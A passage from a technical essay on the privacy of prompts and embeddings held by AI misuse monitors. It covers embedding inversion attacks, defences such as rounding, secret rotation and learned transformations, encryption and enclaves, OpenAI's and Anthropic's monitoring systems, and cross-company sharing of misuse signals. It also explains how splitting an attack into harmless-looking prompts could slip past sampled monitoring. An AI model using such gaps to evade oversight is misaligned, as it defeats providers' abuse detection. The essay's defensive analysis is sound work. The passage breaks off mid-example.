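**Principal component analysis** finds the direction along which a sample of embeddings varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. The provider stores each embedding's position along the first few hundred directions and discards the rest. This may remove rare details such as names, but the method isn't designed to remove private information. It may also remove the signs of a rare kind of attack, especially if the provider chose the directions using ordinary traffic.

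**Random projection** shortens each embedding by multiplying it by a fixed table of random numbers. It roughly preserves the distances between embeddings, with a typical error of 1/√(2*k*) for *k* stored numbers, or about 4% for 256. This is useful for clustering, but it preserves small distances as well as large ones. In the invented sick-note example, the versions with "Nair" and "Nayar" would still be about 0.16 apart, so an attacker who has the table and knows the rest of the wording could distinguish them.

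**Matryoshka encoders** learn to put the most broadly useful information at the start of an embedding. During training, the developer calculates the loss for the first 64 numbers as if they were a complete embedding, then for the first 128, and so on, and adds up the losses. The provider can then shorten an embedding by cutting numbers off the end. OpenAI lets customers shorten text-embedding-3-small embeddings, but Elaasar and Lopes attacked only the full 1,536 numbers, so their results don't show how much shortening would protect against their attack.

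To test a related design, Zhuang and colleagues trained one search encoder that produced embeddings of 768 numbers and another with an added layer that reduced them to 256. They trained vec2text separately for each, so the attack was adapted to the shorter embeddings. Exact recovery of 32-token passages still fell from 43.0% to 5.9%, and token F1 from 90.9 to 59.9. Search results were only slightly worse, with an answer among the first ten for 73.1% of questions instead of 74.8%.

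The shorter embeddings have 17 times as many bits as the passages need, so lack of space can't explain the fall in exact matches to 5.9%. The encoder may have dropped wording that searches don't use. At a token F1 of 60, a thief could still read much of the text, and the study didn't count recovered names. The study also reports two exact-match rates for the same full-length encoder, 43.0% and 54.6%, without explaining the difference. Its smaller effects may be unreliable, but the fall to 5.9% is much larger than this gap.

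A provider can also reduce leakage by choosing a different encoder. Zhuang and colleagues recovered 63.1% of passages from an encoder based on SimLM, whose developers trained it to produce embeddings that a weak model could turn back into text. That encoder was only slightly better at search than their ordinary one, finding an answer in the top ten results for 75.0% of questions instead of 74.8%. They also advise against averaging token vectors, because an encoder that used the vector of a special marker token instead leaked less. But when both kinds of encoder were trained for search and used the same similarity measure, the recovery rates were 57.9% with averaging and 50.0% with the marker token, a difference that could be chance.

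### Rounding the numbers

To round an embedding to 8 bits, a provider can divide the range of its values into about 255 equal steps and store each value as the number of the nearest step. If the largest value is 0.127, each step is 0.001. The provider then stores 0.0364 as 36, which anyone reading the record converts back to 0.036.

Seputis and colleagues tested this on GTR-base embeddings from five search collections. The table shows search quality (NDCG@10) and vec2text's BLEU score before and after rounding.

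| Collection | Search, before | Search, after | BLEU, before | BLEU, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ArguAna (arguments) | 0.281 | 0.281 | 59.1 | 19.0 |
| FiQA (finance) | 0.207 | 0.206 | 38.5 | 16.0 |
| NFCorpus (nutrition and medicine) | 0.246 | 0.245 | 63.1 | 20.7 |
| Quora (short questions) | 0.844 | 0.844 | 35.9 | 27.3 |
| SciFact (scientific abstracts) | 0.261 | 0.256 | 56.6 | 24.2 |

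Rounding hardly affected search but cut BLEU by more than half on four of the collections. It protected the Quora questions least, which are the closest to what people type into a chatbot. Seputis and colleagues prefer rounding to noise because the provider doesn't have to tune it, whereas the wrong amount of noise can ruin search.

This is more protection than the size of the rounding error would suggest. With steps of 0.001, rounding typically moves each number by about 0.0003. Morris and colleagues added noise more than three times as large to embeddings from the same encoder, and vec2text lost only a tenth of its BLEU score. A few unusually large numbers in an embedding would make the steps coarser, which could explain some of the extra protection, but something else in the test may also have contributed. A designer should repeat the experiment before relying on the result.

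Seputis and colleagues also used published attack models that had not been trained on rounded embeddings. They acknowledge that an attacker could train a model on rounded embeddings or try to remove the rounding error before the attack, as Wang and colleagues did with noise.

Rounding always gives the same result for the same text, so a thief gains nothing by averaging repeated copies of a prompt. But a thief with the encoder can round the embedding of a guess in the same way and look for a perfect match. This works even if the provider keeps only one bit per number, recording whether each is positive or negative. For typical embeddings, the share of signs that differ between two texts is roughly

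$$\frac{\arccos(\text{cosine similarity})}{\pi}$$

The "Nair" and "Nayar" prompts have a similarity of 0.987, so about 5% of their signs differ (79 of 1,536). The correct guess would match virtually all of the stored signs. An attacker who knows the rest of the sentence can therefore still pick the right name from a record of only 192 bytes.

Product quantization is a more flexible kind of rounding. The provider cuts each embedding into pieces and stores, for each piece, the number of the closest match in a codebook of 256 typical pieces. Zhuang and colleagues report that this reduced exact recovery from 43.0% to zero and BLEU from 79.2 to 2.2, while search stayed as good as before.

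That result is hard to believe. One version split the embedding into 768 pieces of one number each and rounded each number to one of 256 values. If the numbers roughly follow a bell curve, rounding to well-chosen values would move the embedding by less than 1% of its length. Such a small change shouldn't stop an attack trained on embeddings rounded this way.

One possible explanation is that the attack received the codebook numbers rather than the values they stand for. The paper doesn't specify which it received. Codes 17 and 18 can stand for very different values, so it would be hard to train a model on them directly. A thief with the codebook could convert the codes back into approximate embeddings before running the attack. The monitor needs the codebook to run searches, so a thief who copies the database may well get the codebook too.

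### Secret scaling and rotation

Zhuang and colleagues also multiplied every embedding by −2.6 and kept the number secret. This left search results unchanged, because it scaled every comparison equally. Vec2text's exact recovery fell from 54.6% to zero and its BLEU score from 85.3 to 1.1, but they did not adjust the attack for the change.

*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) treats secret scaling as no defence, because an attacker can cancel it by dividing each embedding by its length. If the secret factor were −2.6, the minus sign would remain, but the attacker could try both signs. An attacker who had one original embedding and its stored version could find the factor without guessing the sign, by dividing the stored numbers by the originals.

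A secret rotation is harder to undo. It turns all the embeddings by the same angles, so the numbers change but the lengths and similarities do not. Suppose embeddings have two numbers and the provider uses the rotation

$$\mathbf{R} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

This rotates every embedding by about 53 degrees. One prompt's embedding changes from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), and another's changes from (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 1). Their similarity is 1×0.8 + 0×0.6 = 0.8 before the rotation and 0.6×0 + 0.8×1 = 0.8 after it. Matching and clustering therefore work exactly as before, provided the monitor rotates the embeddings of new prompts in the same way.

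Suppose a thief knows the text of the first prompt and can use the encoder. The thief embeds it, gets (1, 0), and sees that the provider stored (0.6, 0.8). In two dimensions, this one pair is enough to calculate the angle. The thief rotates the other stored embedding back by 53 degrees, gets (0.8, 0.6), and can attack it with ordinary vec2text.

For embeddings with 1,536 numbers, the thief needs about 1,536 sufficiently varied pairs to recover the whole rotation, and fewer pairs reveal part of it. A customer who later steals the log could create these pairs by sending that many prompts. The calculation is easy. If the columns of **E** are the original embeddings and those of **S** are the stored ones, a standard routine called singular value decomposition splits **SE**ᵀ into **UΣV**ᵀ, and the best-fitting rotation is **UV**ᵀ. (The result can include a mirror image, which the thief can undo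 in the same way.)

Chen and colleagues tested ALGEN, their linear alignment attack, on two sets of embeddings. They had shuffled the entries of one set in a secret order, which works like a rotation, and applied a secret linear transformation to the other. The table shows the results on sentence pairs.

| Encoder | Protection | Attack's ROUGE-L | Classifier accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
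| T5 | None | 42.9 | 63 |
| T5 | Shuffling | 35.3 | 63 |
| T5 | Linear transformation | 39.4 | 63 |
| text-embedding-ada-002 | None | 38.2 | 74.5 |
| text-embedding-ada-002 | Shuffling | 33.9 | 72 |
| text-embedding-ada-002 | Linear transformation | 31.7 | 64.5 |

The attack lost less than a fifth of its score in every case. In theory, a fixed shuffle shouldn't weaken it, because the alignment step adjusts for the new order. The small drop probably comes from other details of the test.

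*Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) applies secret rotations to the activations inside a language model. According to the paper, this stops an attacker from looking up tokens directly in a public table, but doesn't rule out attacks that recover the rotation or learn an alignment.

A secret rotation could help against a thief who has only the stored embeddings and no matched pairs. But the thief could still group similar prompts and link accounts, because rotation preserves the similarities between embeddings. Zhuang and colleagues suggest giving each user a different transformation, which would prevent such comparisons. It would also stop the monitor from comparing accounts, unless the provider kept every user's transformation and reversed them first.

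### Transformations trained to defeat an inverter

A provider can also train a network to remove the wording from embeddings while keeping what the monitor needs. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Privacy Risks in LLM Embeddings from Embedding Inversion*, call their version Eguard. Its network *g* turns each embedding **e** into a protected one of the same length. The aim is to minimise

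$$\alpha\, I(x;\, g(\mathbf{e})) - I(g(\mathbf{e});\, y)$$

Here *x* is the text, *y* is the correct answer to a task such as classifying the text, and *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The number α sets the weight given to privacy. (The paper's equations have the opposite signs, which would preserve the text and discard the answer, but its description makes the aim clear.) Mutual information is hard to calculate for text, so the researchers estimate it with another network that compresses the text into numbers.

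They attacked the embeddings with a GPT-2 model trained to write out the original text. The table shows the results for embeddings from T5.

| Task | Attack's token F1, before | Attack's token F1, with Eguard | Task score, before | Task score, with Eguard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 93.9 | 4.8 | 94.3 | 93.8 |
| Relation between two sentences | 96.5 | 5.4 | 81.4 | 81.8 |
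| Finding similar questions | 98.2 | 3.6 | 96.9 | 96.7 |
| Summarising | 95.2 | 3.6 | 39.6 | 38.3 |

This study includes adaptive attacks, unlike the tests of secret scaling. In one, Liu and colleagues gave the attacker access to Eguard and trained the inverter on protected embeddings from all the datasets. The inverter reached an F1 of around 6. In another, they trained a network to turn protected embeddings back into the originals, which allowed them to recover fewer than 8% of the tokens.

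These tests are useful, but neither attack passes its guesses through the encoder and Eguard to compare the results with the target embedding. Most of Vec2text's success comes from this kind of check, and an attacker with a copy of Eguard could use it too. The attack scores are also suspiciously low. ALGEN had a ROUGE-L of 12 on sentence pairs even with random embeddings. ROUGE-L and F1 are different measures, but an F1 of 5 may mean that the attack models didn't train properly.

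A monitor would also need Eguard to work on tasks it wasn't trained for, since new kinds of abuse keep appearing. Liu and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on others, and it did better when the training set was larger. When they applied it to embeddings from an encoder it hadn't seen, both privacy and accuracy fell noticeably, so a provider that changes its encoder should expect to retrain Eguard.

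The tests measured how well words could be recovered from the embeddings, but not whether facts could be inferred from them. A protected embedding that still reveals whether a film review is positive might also reveal whether a prompt is about an illness. The provider has no reason to expect Eguard to prevent this unless the training explicitly penalises that inference.

Tests of other learned defences are weaker or less relevant. *Transform Before You Query* (2025) describes STEER, which maps embeddings from one encoder's space into another's. Vec2text's BLEU score fell from 52.5 to between 0.8 and 2.6, while search accuracy dropped by only about 1%. But the attack generally did better when the mapping was more accurate, which suggests the protection comes mostly from errors in the mapping. An attacker who trained on the mapped embeddings might learn to allow for these errors. *Concept-Aware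 Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* describes a method that learns which numbers in an embedding carry sensitive information and adds noise mainly to those. The method reduced leakage across three attack models, but a designer would still need to test it against attacks trained on its protected embeddings.

Feng and colleagues' system, SHAQ, stores embeddings of questions that the text could answer instead of the text's own embedding. A language model writes the questions, and SHAQ selects ten varied ones and stores their embeddings in random order. They tested it on ten search collections, with texts cut to 32 tokens. On average, the word overlap between vec2text's reconstructions and the original text (ROUGE-1, out of 100) fell from 91 to 27, while search quality (NDCG@10) fell from 0.43 to 0.42. An attacker who knew how SHAQ worked and combined several questions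 raised the overlap to 34.

For a monitor, SHAQ resembles Clio's use of summaries, but with ten embeddings per prompt instead of one. A question such as "How do I ask for a sick note during chemotherapy?" would hide Priya Nair's name but not her illness. Together, the ten questions contained between 48% and 80% of the original text's tokens, depending on the collection. SHAQ shuffles the embeddings to make it harder to tell which questions came from the same text, but it needs a list that links each embedding to its source. Anyone who steals that list can undo the shuffling immediately.

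## Encrypting embeddings and limiting who can process them

Like SHAQ, encryption relies on keeping one small secret, the key. It protects the data far better, because encrypted numbers look random to anyone without the key. Decryption also restores the original embedding exactly, so the monitor loses no accuracy. But with ordinary encryption, the embeddings have to be decrypted for every search, so the protection depends on who or what can decrypt them and on what leaves the system afterwards.

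### Who holds the key

A storage system with encryption at rest encrypts data when writing it to disk and decrypts it when an authorised program reads it. Azure AI Content Safety, a Microsoft service that screens text and images for harmful content, does this with a standard 256-bit cipher. According to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety encryption of data at rest*, customers don't have to change their software, and Microsoft manages the keys by default.

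Encrypting stored embeddings protects them from someone who steals a disk or a backup, but not from an employee or intruder who can use the monitor's search program, because the storage system decrypts whatever that program requests. Users must still trust the provider and everyone who can log in to its systems.

Microsoft also lets customers manage their own keys. In the usual arrangement, the provider's software encrypts the records with a data key, and a key service in the customer's cloud account encrypts the data key with a master key. To read a record, the software has to send the key service a request to decrypt the data key. The customer can log these requests or refuse them.

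OpenAI offers such a feature on Amazon's cloud. The customer keeps the master key and gives OpenAI a "role", a set of permissions that OpenAI's software uses inside the customer's account. This lets OpenAI use the master key to decrypt data without having a copy of it. An intruder who takes over that software can also decrypt data until the customer notices and withdraws permission.

### Computing on encrypted embeddings

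Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer. A simple version hides each number by adding a secret random number to it and keeping only the last three digits of the sum. If an embedding is (3, 1, 2) and the secret numbers are (412, 77, 650), the database stores (415, 78, 652).

A probe with weights (2, 5, 1) should return 3×2 + 1×5 + 2×1 = 13. The database applies the weights to the stored numbers and gets 1,872, or 872 after dropping the first digit. The key holder applies them to the secret numbers and gets 1,859, or 859. The difference is 13, and the calculation reveals neither the embedding nor the score to the database. In this version, the key holder does as much arithmetic as the database. Practical schemes avoid this duplicated work and can also multiply two encrypted numbers.

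Data encrypted with those schemes takes up much more space. With typical settings, one encrypted block in the widely used CKKS scheme occupies about 446 kilobytes and holds 4,096 numbers. An embedding of 1,536 numbers needs 6 kilobytes unencrypted, so a block that holds only one embedding is 73 times as large. Filling every block reduces the ratio to about 27, so the embeddings of a million prompts take up roughly 170 gigabytes instead of 6. Arithmetic on encrypted data is also often hundreds or thousands of times slower. Finding the closest match takes even more computation, because CKKS supports addition and multiplication but no direct way to check which of two encrypted scores is larger.

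Homomorphic encryption suits a provider that rents a database, because the database company can't read the embeddings. Everyone must still trust the key holder, who can decrypt all of them. If the customer holds the key, the provider can't read the embeddings either, but then only the customer can decrypt the misuse score, and a malicious customer could report a false one.

The scores can also leak the embedding. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, and its dot products with (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 0.6 and 0.8. The embedding must then be (0.6, 0.8). For an embedding of 1,536 numbers, exact scores against 1,536 linearly independent known vectors are enough to recover it. Encrypting the store therefore gains a provider little if analysts can run unlimited searches and see exact scores. Returning only "match" or "no match" reveals much less per search.

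A related method, private information retrieval, hides which record someone is looking up. The searcher sends an encrypted list with a 1 for the wanted record and a 0 for every other. The database multiplies each record by its entry and adds up the results to get an encrypted copy of the wanted record. A provider could use this to fetch an entry from a contractor's library of attacks without revealing which one. But the database has to process every record for each lookup, because skipping one would reveal that the searcher didn't want it.

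SHAQ needs fewer computing resources than homomorphic encryption to withhold text from a database company. Its question embeddings take only about ten times as much space as a single embedding, and an ordinary database can search them. But they are unencrypted, so the company could still invert them.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, decrypts data only inside isolated hardware. The calculations then run at close to normal speed, and the machine's operator isn't meant to be able to see them. Users need some proof that they are connected to a real enclave running the right program, which remote attestation provides:

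1. The chip computes a cryptographic hash of the program it has loaded, called a measurement.
2. It signs the measurement with a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
3. The user's software checks the signature and compares the measurement with a published list of approved programs.
4. If both are right, it encrypts the prompt with a temporary key that only the enclave shares.

Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a system of this kind for tasks such as summarising messages. A third party keeps the list of approved measurements, so Meta can't quietly substitute another program. Requests also travel through an outside company's relay, which hides the user's IP address from Meta.

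Running a language model this way requires attestation for both the graphics processor and the main processor. *OpenPcc* (2026) presents open-source software that attests both. In a test with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the software's checks added less than 10% to the graphics processor's computing time, not counting the slowdown from the secure hardware itself. This approach is still far faster than homomorphic encryption.

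A monitor could compute each embedding inside an enclave, store it encrypted, and release the key only to an enclave with an approved measurement. Searches would work as well as they do on an unprotected store. Analysts couldn't browse the embeddings, though, so they would find it harder to discover new kinds of abuse unless the enclave also produced cluster descriptions they could read.

The provider's staff are shut out only if the approved program gives them no way in. *Is private inference real yet?*, a review of commercial services, describes one service that in May 2026 ran models from a development version of its software, with a startup script that let the operator log in remotely. The script was part of the measured program, so the attestation was accurate even though the program had a back door. The review concludes that no check by the user's software could fix this. Another service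 did better by publishing every change of measurement, which let users' software refuse to connect until someone had reviewed the new version.

Even with a sound program, users must trust the chip's manufacturer. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, they must also trust the companies that run the network and the abuse-monitoring systems. A monitor that receives prompts outside the enclave can undo the enclave's protection.

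### A request through Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing (PSP) limits access to stored prompts without replacing them with embeddings. OpenAI previewed it in August 2026 for business customers with zero data retention. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You* says OpenAI began introducing it in phases on September 22. PSP doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT accounts.

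Suppose Priya Nair types her request for a sick note into a chatbot that a hospital runs on OpenAI's models. The steps below combine OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) with the account of the storage process that Convective, a consultancy, gives from OpenAI's guide for customers:

1. The model answers, and automated systems check the exchange. If they don't select it, OpenAI doesn't retain it.
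2. If a safety classifier refers the exchange, or a sampling rule picks it, PSP encrypts the prompt and response. It writes them to the hospital's own Amazon or Microsoft cloud storage, where they expire after 30 days. The hospital must not delete them sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the stored record.
3. An automated reviewer examines related exchanges together, looking for patterns that no single exchange would reveal.
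4. If it finds a problem, the hospital receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only the category of activity and its severity.
5. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. The hospital can investigate in its own records and may send OpenAI some of the content to appeal.

The reviewer in step 3 reads the actual prompts. *OpenAI прагне перевершити Anthropic за допомогою нових засобів захисту конфіденційності клієнтів* (Сизов, 2026) describes this reviewer as an AI agent that captures exchanges once something triggers it and analyses them across sessions. Under PSP, OpenAI's software can therefore read the prompts, but its employees can't, provided that the software passes on only what OpenAI says it does.

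A classifier is unlikely to flag a sick note, but the sampling rule might still select it. Without PSP, OpenAI would have kept no copy under zero data retention, and the hospital might not have kept one either. With PSP, the hospital has to hold an encrypted record of Priya's illness for up to 30 days. According to Convective, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt such records if customer-managed keys are turned on, which implies that customers who leave those keys off have weaker protection.

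Like any monitor that stores only some prompts, PSP could miss an attack split into harmless-looking parts. Suppose an attacker spreads a job over ten prompts, none of which the classifier flags, and the sampling rule independently picks 1% of exchanges. The chance that PSP stores at least two of the ten is about 0.4%. OpenAI could raise that chance with a larger sample or a classifier that also flags mildly suspicious prompts, but either would mean storing more of what innocent users write.

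The index deserves more attention. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. PSP must have some way to identify related exchanges. Account numbers and times might be enough for one customer's traffic, but linking different accounts might require embeddings.

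Neither OpenAI's announcement nor its page on data controls lists embeddings among the data that PSP keeps, and Convective doesn't describe what the index contains. If the index included an embedding of each stored exchange, an intruder at OpenAI could try to invert the embeddings without the customer's key. Customers should ask in writing whether OpenAI keeps embeddings, since zero data retention doesn't always cover data computed from prompts. For example, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for customers whose prompts it doesn't store.

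### When OpenAI holds the records

OpenAI's announcement also describes an option, then in development, in which OpenAI stores the encrypted content and the customer controls the keys. OpenAI's data-controls page lists a similar arrangement called Private Retention with PSP, formerly "Eyes Off". OpenAI can require this arrangement by telling a customer in writing and then making a model ineligible for zero data retention for that customer. It then keeps the customer's content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages and excludes it from human review "unless required by applicable law".

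That exception suggests that OpenAI can make the logs readable if it has to, although the data-controls page doesn't say who holds the keys. A court could order OpenAI to hand over the content if OpenAI can decrypt the logs, but would have to go to the customer if only the customer can decrypt them.

Under another setting, Safety Retention, OpenAI's staff may read content that its classifiers flag. OpenAI can impose this setting on a customer to investigate or prevent severe risks, again with written notice. Whether people can read a customer's content therefore depends on the customer's contract and settings as well as on encryption.

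Under Private Retention, OpenAI still makes an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse, and a person reviews them. US law requires the company to report apparent cases. That is a good reason for the exception, but it means PSP's software must have a way to send a customer's content to a human reader when a classifier flags it. Customers have to trust OpenAI to do this only with images that may show abuse.

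### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced a similar system in September 2026, after customers objected to its 30-day retention rule. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes three controls that a customer can turn on separately: storage in the customer's own cloud account, encryption with the customer's own keys, and fully automated review. A bank that turned on only the first would not have its own keys or a guarantee of automated review.

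Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyberweapons or stolen login details. It sends any flags straight to the customer. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers who use their own storage pay their cloud company for that storage.

The window seems to include far more data than PSP keeps. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that eligible customers who use Anthropic's Fable 5 and 5.1 models through Amazon's cloud will have zero data retention until December 31, 2026. After that, Amazon will keep all their traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks, and customers are due to get the option to use their own storage and keys. Keeping all traffic avoids the gaps in PSP's sampling, but it also means Priya's request would certainly be stored.

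The two systems also differ when the customer is the attacker. OpenAI learns the category and severity, so it can close the account. It could also notice if a customer deleted a stored record early, because the index would still point to it. The only flags mentioned in Anthropic's announcement go to the customer. That works well if a thief has stolen a bank's login details, since the bank wants to know. If the customer is running the attack, the flag only warns the attacker. Anthropic may well receive some signal too, but the announcement doesn't describe one.

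### OpenAI's Private Inference pilot

PSP controls access to stored prompts, but the model still has to process each prompt when it arrives. OpenAI's Private Inference is meant to protect prompts during that step. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI introduced it at a developer event on September 29 and began testing it with a small group of business customers on November 25. The models run in enclaves with attestation, so in theory OpenAI's engineers can't read a prompt or its answer while the model is working. *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (凤凰网, 2026) adds that the product is in alpha and has no announced price.

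OpenAI sells Private Inference and PSP as two parts of one package, but its August announcement of PSP doesn't mention enclaves or attestation. Running PSP's reviewer in an attested enclave would let customers check which program reads their stored prompts. Until OpenAI confirms that it does this, customers can't be sure that Private Inference's guarantees cover PSP's monitoring.

### Verification and the burden of investigation

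Outsiders have found it hard to check either company's system. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted in August that nobody outside OpenAI could confirm that PSP finds patterns without staff reading the prompts. In September, *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, objected that both companies promise to limit what their employees can see, while their software has to decrypt and read everything it checks. It added that neither had published an independent audit.

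OpenAI's documentation now refers customers to a technical white paper on PSP, so the complaint about missing details is partly out of date. But a description of the design doesn't prove what the company runs. Gogia thinks such a system is entirely feasible and that verifying it is the hard part.

OpenAI's best answer may be *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, who heads its Private Stack team. Tetali argues that encryption and attestation can give stronger guarantees than policy alone, and that outsiders can audit those guarantees. He also names unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are a particular problem for a misuse monitor because the provider will want to change its detection program often, perhaps within hours of discovering a new attack. Each change produces a new measurement that someone has to review. Publishing the program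 so that anyone can review it would also show attackers what it detects.

Gogia also criticizes zero data retention for moving the work of investigating to the customer instead of removing it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* makes the same point about Anthropic's system, saying that security managers must now staff the alert queue themselves.

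Anthropic replies that many customers asked for this. Banks, law firms and drug companies have rules about who may see certain information, and their own staff are already cleared to see it. OpenAI lets customers share content when they want its help. These replies are convincing for a large bank with a security team, but less so for a small company that has nobody to read an alert at night. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can compare the full evidence from several customers unless those customers share it, so an attacker who uses accounts at five companies might leave each with only a fifth of the evidence.

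### What a stolen key or compromised enclave would expose

Encryption concentrates the risk in a few keys and programs. The table shows what an attacker would gain from each.

| What the attacker obtains | What it exposes |
| --- | --- |
| One customer's storage key and a copy of its PSP records | Up to 30 days of that customer's flagged and sampled prompts and responses |
| A key that the provider uses for every customer, and the store | All customers' stored records |
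| The secret key for homomorphic encryption, and the store | Every embedding, ready for inversion |
| Control of an enclave that reviews stored records | Everything it processes, and any older records it has permission to decrypt |
| A chip's attestation key | New prompts from users who can be tricked into trusting a fake enclave |
| Only the alerts that OpenAI receives | Which accounts the monitor flagged, for what and how severely |

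If one company stores the encrypted records and another holds the key, a thief must break into both to read the records. But an intruder who controls the review software doesn't need to do either, because the software has access to the records and permission to decrypt them. The provider can limit the damage by letting the software open only a few records at a time and alerting the customer to any attempt to open more.

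Stealing an attestation key is difficult but possible. TEE.fail, an attack that academic researchers published in October 2025, extracted such keys from Intel processors using a cheap device attached to a server's memory. The attacker needs physical access to the server, which rules out most outside intruders but not the data centre's operator, the party an enclave is supposed to shut out.

A compromised enclave would expose less if it held embeddings instead of text. PSP stores the text, so an intruder who decrypted Priya's record would immediately be able to read her name and illness. If the record were an embedding, the intruder would still have to invert it. Encrypting embeddings therefore adds a second layer of protection for long documents, which are harder to invert, but the reviewer can only compare prompts, not read them.

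## Sharing misuse signals and the law on embeddings as personal data

Each monitoring system described so far covers one company's traffic, but an attacker can use several companies' services. Someone banned by one provider can open an account the same day with another that doesn't know about the ban. Companies share information about misuse to address this problem. A provider that already stores embeddings might consider sharing those too, since nobody can read them directly.

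### What companies share now

AI companies share misuse signals mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-backed non-profit. Its director, Meserole (2026), told a US congressional subcommittee that its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, they agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new capabilities. According to the Forum's *Progress Update*, they have since exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The agreement also covers suspected attackers and technical signs of cyberattacks. In a May brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) asked for clearer legal frameworks and protections for sharing, so companies may still be withholding some information.

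AI companies also contact each other directly. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using fake accounts to copy Claude's abilities, and said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. Bloomberg reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing signs of such copying through the Forum.

Companies share information about individuals through Lantern, a programme against online child sexual abuse run by the Tech Coalition, an industry group. BSR, a consultancy that assessed the programme, lists names, dates of birth and contact details among the signals that companies may share. It also says participants should review a signal by hand and establish a breach of their own rules before acting on it. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern 2025 transparency report* counts 31 participating companies and nearly a million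 signals that year. The signals contributed to action against 31,504 accounts, 27,646 web addresses and 17,778 pieces of content. That is about one action for every 13 signals, but the other signals weren't necessarily wrong, since many may concern people who don't use the recipient's service.

Neither the Forum nor the Tech Coalition mentions prompt embeddings in these public descriptions. Companies could still be sharing them privately, because the Forum publishes categories of information rather than the information itself.

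### What changes when embeddings leave the provider

A recipient needs the encoder to use shared embeddings, and can also use it to try to invert them. The sender could share only the embeddings of flagged prompts, but some of those prompts will come from innocent people, such as hospital security staff testing their own network.

The sender also loses control of deletion. It may erase its own copy after 30 days, but it can't check that every recipient has done the same, and a copy that resists today's attacks may be vulnerable to new ones next year. Each recipient is also another place the embeddings could be stolen from. If 31 companies each had an independent 2% chance of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach would be 47%.

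PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool for finding known images of child sexual abuse, shows that a signal described as irreversible can turn out to be partly reversible after companies have adopted it. The tool turns an image into a hash of 144 small numbers. Unlike a cryptographic hash, a PhotoDNA hash changes only slightly when someone resizes or lightly edits the image, so companies can recognise altered copies without exchanging the images. Microsoft said the hash was impossible to reverse. In December 2021 Anish Athalye published *Inverting PhotoDNA*, which describes a neural network trained on pairs of ordinary images and their hashes. From a new hash, the network produced a blurry thumbnail that often showed the rough shape of a face or scene.

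The inversion was only partial, since fine detail was missing. But an embedding from text-embedding-3-small takes up 6,144 bytes, compared with 144 for a PhotoDNA hash, so it has far more room for private detail. The Tech Coalition reports that 37 of its members still used PhotoDNA in 2025, more than any other such tool. That seems reasonable, because the hashes find images that do great harm and there is no equally good substitute. Prompt embeddings are harder to justify because substitutes exist.

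### Alternatives to sharing embeddings

The table compares what each company learns from different kinds of sharing.

| What the sender provides | What the recipient learns | What the sender learns | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embeddings of flagged prompts | The subject of each prompt, and often its wording | Nothing | The recipient can invert them |
| Account indicators, such as email addresses | Whom the sender suspects | Nothing, unless the recipient reports back | Attackers change accounts, and a mistake can follow an innocent person |
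| A written description of a technique | How the attack works | Nothing | The recipient has to build its own detector |
| Synthetic examples | What such prompts look like | Nothing | They may miss real variations |
| A trained classifier | A score for each of its own prompts | Nothing | It may reveal some of its training data |
| Private set intersection | Which entries on its list are also on the sender's | The length of the recipient's list | It finds only exact matches |

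**Synthetic examples** can replace shared embeddings for many purposes. The sender describes a misuse technique in general terms, and a language model that has never seen the users' prompts writes a few hundred examples of it. The recipient embeds these with its own encoder, so the companies don't need the same encoder. The sender still has to check that the description contains no private details, and both companies have to guard the examples because they could help an attacker.

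**A classifier** can leak more than its size suggests. Training the simple classifier described earlier means repeatedly adjusting its weights:

$$\mathbf{w} \leftarrow \mathbf{w} + \eta \sum_i (y_i - p_i)\,\mathbf{e}_i$$

Here **e**ᵢ is a training embedding, *y*ᵢ is 1 for an attack and 0 otherwise, *p*ᵢ is the classifier's current estimate and η is the step size. If the weights start at zero, they are always a weighted sum of the training embeddings. The weights of a classifier trained on one attack prompt and many ordinary ones would therefore contain much of the attack prompt's embedding, and a recipient could try to invert them to recover the prompt. With thousands of attack prompts from different users, no single prompt should stand out.

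### Private set intersection with two short lists

Private set intersection lets two companies find the entries their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. Suppose company A has banned the email addresses of Anna, Ben and Carl, and company B has banned those of Ben and Dora.

1. Both companies use the same hash function to turn each address into a number. Anna's becomes 10, Ben's 7, Carl's 5 and Dora's 11.
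2. A picks the secret number 3 and B picks 5. Each raises its own numbers to its secret power, divides by 47 and keeps the remainder. A gets 13, 14 and 31, and B gets 28 and 29.
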